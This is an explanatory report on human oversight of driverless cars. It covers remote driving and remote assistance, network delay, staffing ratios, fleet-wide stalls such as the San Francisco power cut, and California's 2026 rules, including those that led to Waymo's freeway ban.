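The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares these figures with research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but that research is the 2019 experiment, in which 300 ms was the round-trip delay. As round trips, Waymo's delay is about 300 ms for its American agents and 500 ms for those in the Philippines, Nuro's is about 400 ms and Motional's is 380 ms. Only May Mobility's usual delay is clearly below Neumeier's limit. Some of these figures may cover only transmission and exclude delays from cameras, screens and steering.

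The comparison is therefore too lenient for judging whether these people could drive the cars, but too strict for the work most of them do. A steering angle may be right for only a fraction of a second, but the label "parked" on a delivery van can stay correct for half an hour. Moving a Waymo agent from Michigan to the Philippines adds only about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that already takes seconds, and the ADS checks the answer before acting on it. Advice about something that changes quickly, such as a traffic light, can still be out of date when it arrives. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

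Waymo says it has never used remote driving because delay affects remote driving much more than remote assistance. Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its remote staff drive, so its missing figure would be the most useful.

### When the link fails

A remote driver can adapt to some delay, but a broken link leaves a moving car without a driver. If the car waits for half a second without a signal before treating the link as broken, to avoid stopping for every brief interruption, it travels another 6.7 metres at 30 mph before it responds.

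The simplest response to a lost link is to brake in a straight line. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study in which some of them simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle behind. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged the method unsafe because of the risk of a rear-end collision. According to BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remote operation, a straight-line stop may not be low-risk in many situations. The guide calls for vehicles to have enough self-driving capability to stop safely without the link.

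Other engineers have proposed a "free corridor", in which the remote driver always keeps enough clear road ahead for the car to stop if the link breaks. This protects whatever is in front of the car but does little to prevent a driver behind from hitting it when it stops.

Brettin and colleagues point out that an onboard ADS may be unable to back up a remote driver if the network link fails. For example, a remote driver might take over when an automated car reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain. If the link fails partway through, the car must rely on the ADS in conditions it was not designed for.

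One proposal is to define a separate operational domain for remote operation. A person could remotely drive or advise the vehicle only where some system on board could still bring it to a minimal risk condition without the link. For example, the automated driving system might be able to drive on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather, while a separate fallback system can also make a safe stop there in rain. A remote driver may therefore take over when it rains. If neither system can stop the car safely in snow, nobody may drive it remotely in snow, however good the connection is.

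This is a better criterion than network coverage alone, because no operator can guarantee a mobile connection. A map of roads with reliable connections can reduce the number of failures, but the car still needs a way to respond when one happens. The proposal could also spare engineers from certifying the network as a safety component. That would benefit Vay, a Berlin remote-driving company that employs one of the researchers, though Vay would also have to equip its cars with a capable fallback.

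Remote driving is much less appealing as a remedy for whatever the ADS cannot handle if the vehicle must also be able to stop safely without human help. Brettin and colleagues accept that a system with this ability is itself a Level 4 system, and remote driving was supposed to avoid the difficulty of building one. Still, stopping within a few seconds should be easier than completing a trip through roadworks, so a fallback might work in more places than a full ADS. They have not tested this on a road and leave open how to prove that a particular stop is safe enough. They suggest a narrow exception for natural disasters and other emergencies, when people might still drive vehicles remotely outside the domain because leaving someone where they are could be worse.

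### Moving a stuck car at walking pace

Tesla and Waymo have remote tools for a much smaller job, which is to move a car that has stopped in a bad place.

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, an operator may take direct control only after trying every other option. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when the operator takes over, and the software then limits it to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary. Tesla says direct control lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for its own staff or the emergency services to arrive.

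The low starting speed is sensible because it gives the operator time to look around before the car moves. The evidence for the 10 mph (16 km/h) cap is weaker. Delay made Neumeier's participants drive worse in the slalom, which they drove at close to that speed. It had no measurable effect on parking, which they did at about 4 km/h. With the two-second response from the earlier example, a car at 10 mph travels 9 metres before the brakes act and needs about 10 metres in total to stop. The risk may still be small, because edging along an empty street is easier than driving a slalom. The risk would be easier to judge if Tesla published its delay and explained whether the car still brakes for obstacles automatically while the operator drives.

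Waymo's tool is more limited. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

At 2 mph the car moves less than half a metre during a 500 ms delay, so the delay hardly matters. Traffic coming from behind is the greater danger, because a 10-metre move takes about 11 seconds. The agent cannot choose the speed or steer freely, but must still decide whether moving the car for those 11 seconds is safer than leaving it where it is.

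Tesla's operator drives the car, while using Waymo's tool is closer to pressing a button because engineers have largely fixed the movement in advance.

### Remote driving on public roads in 2026

Germany has gone furthest in writing rules for full remote driving. In July 2025, the government issued the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). The regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial with a uniform national permit framework, according to the law firm CMS in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

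The regulation does not require the vehicle to have an ADS. An operator must define where the vehicle will drive, including the network coverage there, and account for weather, time of day and traffic. The vehicle needs a function to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but Brettin and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify in detail how it should work. The applicant and the approving authority must resolve that question, which is the hardest engineering problem. The design matters a great deal because Brettin and colleagues consider 80 km/h potentially permissible under the rules, and at that speed a car covers 11 metres in 500 ms.

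Companies have begun to use remote driving in regular traffic. *Rheinmetall and MIRA Launch Pilot of Future Mobility Pilot together with Rheinbahn* (Larkin, July 2026) reports a pilot on public roads in Düsseldorf involving the defence and technology group Rheinmetall, the remote-driving company MIRA, the local transport operator Rheinbahn and the city's airport. In Las Vegas, Vay began a rental service in 2024 in which a remote driver brings an empty car to the customer, who then drives it normally. This avoids the cost of sending a person with each car. Nobody is on board during the remote part of the trip, but that does not reduce the risk to people outside the car.

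Less is known about Chinese robotaxis. Waymo claims in its letter that some Chinese and American competitors use remote driving, but Waymo is a rival and gives no details of how they use it. Baidu, which runs one of China's largest robotaxi services, announced a 5G remote-driving system in 2020 for exceptional situations that its cars could not handle. The announcement is evidence that Baidu built the system, but not of how often anyone uses it to drive a passenger.

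### A weaker version of the driver's seat

Remote driving puts a person back in the loop, because someone again decides when to steer and brake. How closely that person's role matches an ordinary driver's depends on when they join the trip. A remote driver who brings a rental car across town has followed the traffic from the start, much as an ordinary driver does. Someone called to a stuck robotaxi starts without that context, like a Level 3 driver who has just been asked to take over. If the car is stationary, the remote driver has time to look around. If it were moving, they would have to take over suddenly while relying on delayed video, so designers have good reason to rule out handovers in motion.

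Unlike an ordinary driver, a remote driver also needs the car to take over if the network link fails. This reverses the arrangement at Level 3, where a person is the backup. The car must respond within about a second, possibly in conditions that its designers excluded. Remote driving is therefore a weaker form of control than driving from inside the car, though it is well suited to slow, short moves and carefully chosen routes. At higher speeds, its safety is limited by the car's ability to stop on its own.

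## One team of humans for thousands of vehicles

A remote driver can steer only one car at a time, so a company that relied on remote driving would need about as many drivers as moving cars. Remote assistance takes far fewer people, because each car drives itself for most of its trip and one person can help many cars in turn. The number of cars each person can support depends on how often the cars need help, how long the help takes and whether many cars need it at once.

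### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, described this kind of work long before robotaxis existed. In 1967 he and William Ferrell considered how a person on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the Moon, when a radio signal takes more than two seconds to get there and back. Moving the arm directly would be very slow, so they proposed giving short goals to a computer on the Moon. They called this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic controller, monitors it and intervenes at intervals, while the controller runs the fast decision loop.

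Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A robotaxi company splits these tasks among people who may never meet. Engineers and fleet managers do most of the planning and instructing, remote agents intervene, and engineers study the logs.

Zoox's remote staff monitor the fleet and answer requests for help, while Waymo's only answer requests. Continuous monitoring scales poorly because a person who divided their attention equally among 40 cars would see each one for 1.5 seconds a minute, which is too little to catch most hazards as they develop. Answering requests scales much better because a car that needs no help takes up no staff time. The drawback, which Koopman raised, is that software doesn't request help when it is confident but wrong.

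### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple measure of how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out. Applied to cars, it is

vehicles per person = (time a vehicle runs unaided / time each intervention takes) + 1

The 1 is added for the vehicle that the person is helping while the others run. If a car drives for 29 minutes and 40 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the fan-out is 90. If it drives for only 2 minutes and 40 seconds between requests, the fan-out is 9.

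Both numbers are upper limits. A person could serve 90 cars only if the requests arrived back to back, without overlapping, and the person never took a break. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time a vehicle spends waiting, either in a queue or because the operator has lost track of the situation. The simple formula also uses an average intervention time, although a collision may occupy an agent for far longer than a blocked lane. Fan-out also does not measure how well the agent handles the requests.

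### Too much work and too little

Experiments on people who supervise whole robotaxi fleets are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from military simulations. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. They suggested that performance declines when an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. Missiles are very different from robotaxis, but the threshold is useful for planning because it doesn't depend on the type of vehicle. Applying it would lower a fan-out of 90 vehicles per operator to about 63.

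Too little work causes a different problem, distraction. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues gave people a four-hour shift in which the simulated vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. This looks like Bainbridge's monitoring problem, but distraction did not always do much harm. The second-best participant was distracted for nearly a third of the session yet scored only 1 per cent below the best, because he checked the screen at regular intervals. This is mildly encouraging for systems that alert people when they need help, but less so for systems that rely on people to notice trouble.

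An agent who joins a scene also needs time to understand it. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the final scene. Participants placed the cars more accurately with longer viewing, up to 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The study was about drivers taking over, but the participants watched a screen, much as a remote agent does. It suggests that an agent can judge within seconds whether a van is parked, but should rely on the car for the speed of oncoming traffic, which the car measures directly.

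Employers manage fatigue differently. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, according to Interiano. May Mobility's agents work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the software gives their work to somebody else. None of the companies has published data on whether agents' answers get worse towards the end of a shift, which would be a better guide to fatigue than shift length.

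### What a staffing ratio counts

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The agents share requests from the whole fleet rather than each looking after 43 cars. These figures include the senior team for collisions and cars that are charging or parked.

Waymo's mileage gives a better estimate of the agents' workload. Its cars drove about four million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour. If they averaged 15 to 20 mph, about 1,200 to 1,600 of them were moving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 for each of the 70 agents on duty. The ratio would be higher at busy times. With 70 agents on duty at all times, their shifts total about 42 million seconds a week, so Waymo's cars can't have used more than about 11 seconds of agents' time per mile. The actual figure is probably much lower, because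 agents spend some of their time waiting for requests.

By November 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). With the same 70 agents, there would be about 64 vehicles per agent, but Waymo adjusts its staffing as the rate of requests per mile falls, so the February number may no longer apply.

In November 2023 Cruise, which General Motors owned, said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that the cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4 per cent of the time. These figures imply that an assistant was busy for between 30 and 80 per cent of a shift, and the upper end of that range exceeds the threshold in the missile experiment. The New York Times reported in the same month that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per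 vehicle. The two ratios differ more than twentyfold because remote assistants were only a small part of the operations staff.

Chinese figures are equally hard to compare. Transport ministry guidance from December 2023 calls for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was working towards one remote assistant for every 30 cars. The two ratios may cover different jobs. In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company’s path in autonomous driving*, Peng expects that the ratio of staff to vehicles will not rise significantly as the fleet expands, but gives no number.

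| Operator or authority | People per vehicle | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 1 to 43 | Agents on duty, against the whole fleet |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 1 to 15–20 | Remote assistants, against driverless cars |
| Cruise, as The New York Times reported | 1.5 to 1 | All operations staff |
| Pony.ai, 2025 | 1 to 30 | A target for remote assistants |
| Chinese guidance, December 2023 | At least 1 to 3 | Remote safety operators |

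A high ratio of cars to people can mean that the cars rarely need help or that they wait a long time for it. Telling which is true requires figures on help requests and waiting times, which companies treat as trade secrets.

### When every car sends a request at once

Suppose a company has 2,000 cars on the road, and each sends a request every 30 minutes that takes 20 seconds to answer. The requests keep

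2,000 × 20/1,800 ≈ 22

agents busy. The company needs a few more than 22, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, the standard formula for telephone queues implies that about six in ten requests would have to wait with 24 agents on duty, but only one in twelve with 30. Keeping agents below 70 per cent busy would take 32.

Suppose a citywide problem makes each car send a request every 3 minutes. By the same calculation, the company would need 222 agents. If it has 40 on duty, which was plenty an hour earlier, it can answer only two requests a second, while the cars send about eleven.

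The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars send no further requests. At that point, about 320 cars are driving, 40 are getting an answer and the other 1,640 are standing still, each for nearly 14 minutes. The queue builds quickly: about 500 cars would be waiting after the first minute and nearly 1,400 after five. By the time a manager has called in extra staff, most of the fleet is already stationary, and any cars waiting in traffic lanes will be delaying everyone else.

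These numbers are invented, but they show why a ratio that works every ordinary day may not work in an extraordinary event. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day. Those records help predict demand on a Friday evening, but they are a poor guide to an event that has never happened on that scale.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before they cross.

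Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses robotaxi services. Traffic signals were dark from about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at the junctions where they had stopped. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

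Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a stoppage. Many cars stopped more than once, so several reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 per cent of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars.

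Stationary Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The Voice of San Francisco reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. In January, a Waymo representative had conceded only a "small number of instances" in which the company's cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

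Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That number does not quite explain an overload. Even if all 7,000 crossings had fallen within two hours and each had needed a 20-second answer, they would have occupied only about 19 agents. Answers may have taken much longer than usual, cars may have sent repeated requests, or only some of the staff may have been free and qualified to respond. Cars may also have lost their connections, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut disrupted mobile networks. The number of requests and the waiting times would settle the question, but Waymo has not published them.

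According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Fan-out assumes that each vehicle's problem is separate, but even perfect advice to the third car in a blocked queue won't help until the first one moves.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, since signals had been dark for five hours when the requests surged, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. Part of that delay was deliberate, to let passengers already on trips reach their destinations. But the surge also came from a design choice, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted them to a large one.

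### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context, so they need confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert. At a city hearing in March 2026, company representatives also described better staffing during major incidents and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

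Marking the region is the most promising of these changes. Hiring ten times as many agents for one evening in several years would be very expensive, and they would be bored the rest of the time. When one person marks a blacked-out district, that single decision above the loop can replace thousands of separate answers. But a mistaken mark would affect cars across the whole district. If the power were still on, they might be too ready to treat a signal they could not see properly as dark.

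City supervisors were more concerned about the agents in the Philippines. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo product director replied that the agents' location had made no difference that night. He is probably right, since the extra distance adds almost no delay to a wait of several minutes. The number of agents available matters much more, and Waymo would not say how many it had added.

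Zoox's managers track how busy its remote staff are. When the staff are overstretched, one response listed in Zoox's letter to Senator Markey is to reduce the number of available robotaxis. This blunter method limits the cars to the number the existing staff can handle, rather than adding staff. It works best before a surge, because withdrawing a car that is already stuck takes up staff time.

A storm in the San Francisco area tested the same idea on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, Waymo tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported traffic jams around the stranded cars. Acting early probably reduced the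 number of cars that got stuck, but there is no way to tell by how much.

### When nobody answers

Every company that replied to Senator Markey about lost connections has a fallback. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, Zoox's can pull over without help, and Nuro's come to what the company calls a safe state.

During the power cut, Waymo's cars could still have been connected to the operations centre, and they were designed to wait until an agent responded. A long queue left them at the junction, although they would have pulled over to the kerb if they had lost the connection. One remedy would be a time limit after which a car treats no response as a lost connection and looks for somewhere to park. The car would need to act early, while it still had room to move.

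In Wuhan, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across the city from 8.57 pm on 31 March 2026, after a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, Caixin Global (2026) reported. At least 100 cars were affected, some of them in traffic lanes, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). One passenger spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey. His car had stopped on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer. The doors would open, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the back of stationary cars.

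Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the most likely cause was a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. If so, extra agents would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars. More staff can shorten a queue, but a fleet that depends on one central system also needs cars that can move out of traffic without it.

### Stops that cause harm

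The minimal risk condition is supposed to be the safe outcome when everything else fails, but a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that trying to reach it can be dangerous. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her as well and stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. The car then drove towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres) before it stopped again.

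A car pulling over covers 6 metres in only a few seconds. No remote agent could have received the video, understood it and intervened in that time, however many agents were on duty. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay in place after this kind of crash.

The crash complicates Smith's argument that a vehicle should be expected to reach the shoulder when it can, because this car should have stayed in its lane. The best place to stop depends on what has just happened, which the car had misjudged.

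Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of stops that went badly. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly obstructed traffic, including on a ramp. In March 2026 a robotaxi in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping lowers the vehicle's risk of a collision but can shift danger and work to other people.

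The cases support that argument, but they cannot show how common such failures are. Tandon and colleagues drew them from news reports, court papers and hearings, which leave out the thousands of times a car stops at the kerb without causing trouble. The Cruise crash also doesn't quite fit the paper's title, because the car dragged the pedestrian when it moved off again.

Tandon and colleagues recommend software that can recognise people with authority over the road and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. This still seems to be hard, since Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November 2026 partly because the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Tandon and colleagues also recommend more guidance from remote humans, which would help a single confused car but would add to the queue in a power cut.

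Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the March hearing that firefighters can phone Waymo to have a car moved, but that they cannot always get through and the remote staff sometimes cannot move it. First responders moved two cars by hand during the power cut. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software, so that cars would stay away from a scene without anyone having to call or an agent having to be available. Waymo's incident manager said he was willing to discuss the idea but could not commit to it.

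## Human control through permits, limits and orders

San Francisco's firefighters wanted to keep robotaxis away from emergencies without having to phone Waymo. California gave them a version of this in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, a month after the city's hearing. An official who declares a no-entry zone, a fleet manager who closes a street and a regulator who bars a company from freeways all act from above the loop. They change where, when or how fast the software may drive, without steering any car themselves.

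### Controls from fastest to slowest

| Control | Time until it takes effect | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking by the ADS | About 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | A collision with something the software has recognised | Anything the software misreads |
| A remote agent's answer | Seconds, or longer in a queue | A wrong move by a car that has requested help | Sudden hazards, and mistakes that trigger no request |
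| A no-entry zone | Up to two minutes for the company to direct its cars, plus driving time | More cars arriving at a fire or a shooting | The first car at the scene, and any car that cannot move |
| A company's order to its fleet | Minutes, once somebody decides | Repeats of a known problem wherever the company operates | The incidents that reveal the problem |
| A state restriction | Days | Repeats on the roads or at the times it covers | The same problem in other states |
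| A recall with new software | Weeks or months | The same fault in every car | Situations the correction does not cover |
| A permit to start service | Months | Service by a system that is plainly not ready | Rare faults, and faults in later software |

The slower controls generally reach more cars and last longer, but most depend on somebody noticing a problem. Suppose a crew closes a mile of freeway at night, and a driverless car's software fails to recognise the signs. At 60 mph the car passes through the closure in a minute. It may still brake for a worker it detects, but it doesn't ask a remote agent for help because the software has registered no difficulty. If the crew phones the company, a manager can keep the company's other cars off that road within minutes, and a regulator can keep them off for months, but both act too late to stop the first car.

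### Testing before permission

The California Department of Motor Vehicles summarises its approach in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then with nobody at the wheel, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy lorries.

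The 50,000-mile requirement can expose a system that is plainly not ready, but it is too short to show that a system drives as safely as people do. Waymo's fleet drove that distance about every two hours in February 2026. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driverless system would have an 80 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a reportable crash. A system with five times that crash rate would still have a better than one-in-three chance.

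The company must also submit a safety case, which California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover component failures, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, the AI software, cyber-attacks and daily operations. For driverless cars, it must also state what triggers a request for remote assistance, how long responses take, and the average and maximum delay on the link. The DMV should therefore receive the kind of delay figures that Aurora and Tesla did not give Senator Markey. The required items do not include how often people help, which all seven companies withheld from him.

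The reliability of a safety case depends on its reviewers, because the company that writes it wants the permit. The DMV may consult outside experts, but the rules do not require it to.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the later changes that need advance approval. They include operating on a new type of road or in a new area, changing the hours of service, adding a vehicle model, removing a restriction such as a weather limit, and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. For each of these, a company operating ordinary cars must update its safety case and complete at least 25,000 test miles.

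A company can replace the driving software in all its cars without returning to the DMV, provided the cars stay within the limits of the permit. The state approves where and under what conditions the cars can drive, leaving the company to approve the software. A release like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses in 2025 would need no prior approval from the state.

If a regulator had to approve every software release, it would delay fixes as well as faulty updates. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to report major changes in driving behaviour to the DMV, along with the results of replaying past failures on the new software.

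### Who may drive or assist from a distance

California applies very different standards to remote drivers and remote assistants. It defines both roles much as J3016 does, so how closely the state checks a person also depends on whether that person drives or advises, a question on which Koopman and Waymo disagree.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | No |
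| Driving licence | Valid, and held for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt anyone, and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in ten years | No requirement |
| Continuing checks | Enrolment in a scheme that notifies employers of changes to a driver's record | No equivalent |
| Training | Assessment and certification for each driving task | Assessment and certification for each type of request |
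| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |
| Staffing | The company must describe how it makes drivers available | The company must describe how it decides how many assistants to have available |
| Power over the vehicle | Must be able to immobilise it, or have it moved as emergency officials direct, and to stop it in its path | The same |

Remote drivers of heavy lorries must also meet federal standards for commercial licences, working hours and drug testing.

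Under these definitions, an operator who steers a stuck car at 5 mph is a remote driver and needs a permit. An assistant who tells a waiting car whether a traffic light is green needs only a licence and training, although a wrong answer could send the car into a busy junction. Driving skill matters less for that job, so a lighter check of the assistant's driving record is defensible. The case for applying the fatigue rule only to drivers is weaker, since a tired assistant is also more likely to misread a scene.

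The last row of the table shows that an assistant in California must be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there. The ADS should not reject this order, so the companies' claim that assistants only advise does not fully fit the rules. The order gives the assistant some of the authority of a person on the loop, though the rules do not require anyone to watch a car continuously.

The staffing rule would have been relevant to the San Francisco power cut, because the DMV can now see how a company calculates the number of assistants it needs and ask whether the calculation allows for a citywide surge in requests. But the rule sets no minimum number of assistants and no maximum wait for a car that has requested help.

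### Agents in the Philippines

The requirements for remote drivers and assistants don't specify where either must work. The employer-notification scheme for remote drivers relies on California driving records, which probably makes a foreign workforce impractical. Assistants must hold a valid driving licence, but the requirements don't specify which country must issue it.

Waymo is the only one of Markey's seven companies that uses remote staff abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo's safety chief disclosed the use of staff in the Philippines at the Senate hearing in February 2026. Markey argued that using agents abroad could put safety, privacy and national security at risk. He asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across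 the industry and said he was working on legislation to regulate it.

The safety argument is the weakest of these if it is based on distance, because the longer link adds very little delay. A better reason for concern is that a distant agent may not know local traffic law, but an agent in Arizona may not know the rules in Texas either. Testing agents on the law of each state where the cars drive would address this, wherever they work.

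Foreign staff are also harder for US authorities to inspect or question. An investigator can visit an operations centre in Michigan and interview the person who answered a car's request, but may need a foreign government's cooperation to do the same in the Philippines. Live video of American streets and passengers leaves the country, and the risk depends on what agents can record and who else can access it. Waymo keeps its senior emergency team in the United States, which partly answers the objection, but ordinary agents abroad still influence what cars do in traffic.

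### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect a fleet

During the December 2025 power cut, a San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. Since 1 July 2026, a company seeking a permit for driverless cars in California has had to certify that its staff will answer its emergency line within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. An official standing beside a car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through the car's two-way voice link.

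These limits cover only how quickly a company must answer. The rules set no deadline for moving the car, although firefighters had also complained about delays in moving cars. A company must have staff who can immobilise the car, direct it to move or let an official move it, but a car trapped behind other stalled cars might be unable to move even when ordered to.

An emergency official can also send a geofencing message, which identifies an area by street address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area and avoid it for as long as the official specifies. The California DMV calls this a temporary "do not enter" zone, and a company whose cars violate it may face restrictions or suspension.

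The two minutes cover only the time until the company issues the direction. At 20 mph a car travels about a kilometre in that time, so one already a few streets away may reach the fire before then. Cars inside the zone then have to find a way out, perhaps past hoses and fire engines. The system should work best in a long emergency, when it can keep away dozens of cars that would otherwise arrive over the following hours.

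Officials may use any common means of communication, which makes the system easy for a small fire department to adopt. But the company may then have to confirm who sent a message and convert an address into a boundary on the cars' map within the same two minutes. After an official asks to use the system, the company has up to 30 business days to set it up, so a city that first asks during a disaster may not have it in time.

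### Waymo on the freeway

The DMV can also restrict a company's permit without suspending it. It may reduce the number of cars, shorten their hours, bar them from certain areas, types of road or weather conditions, or require a person in the vehicle. The DMV first used these powers prominently under the new rules in a case involving Waymo's freeway service, which had started in California and Arizona in 2025.

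Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in San Francisco in May, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). They passed ramp closure signs and entered planned work zones, including lanes where crews were working, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). On 20 April, Waymo's safety committee began reviewing an incident from 11 April, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving in May, and the DMV dates the Californian incidents that prompted the restrictions to 18 May.

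A federal recall of 3,871 vehicles followed in June. Quartz (2026) attributed the problem to software that sometimes failed to detect closure signs and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. A car changing lanes to avoid a slow lorry might, for example, enter a lane that workers had closed. The remedy combined new software with extra operating procedures. A copy of the federal record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), dates the software update from 16 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the cars' return on 29 July.

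On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

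The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. The order applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV announced the order six days later.

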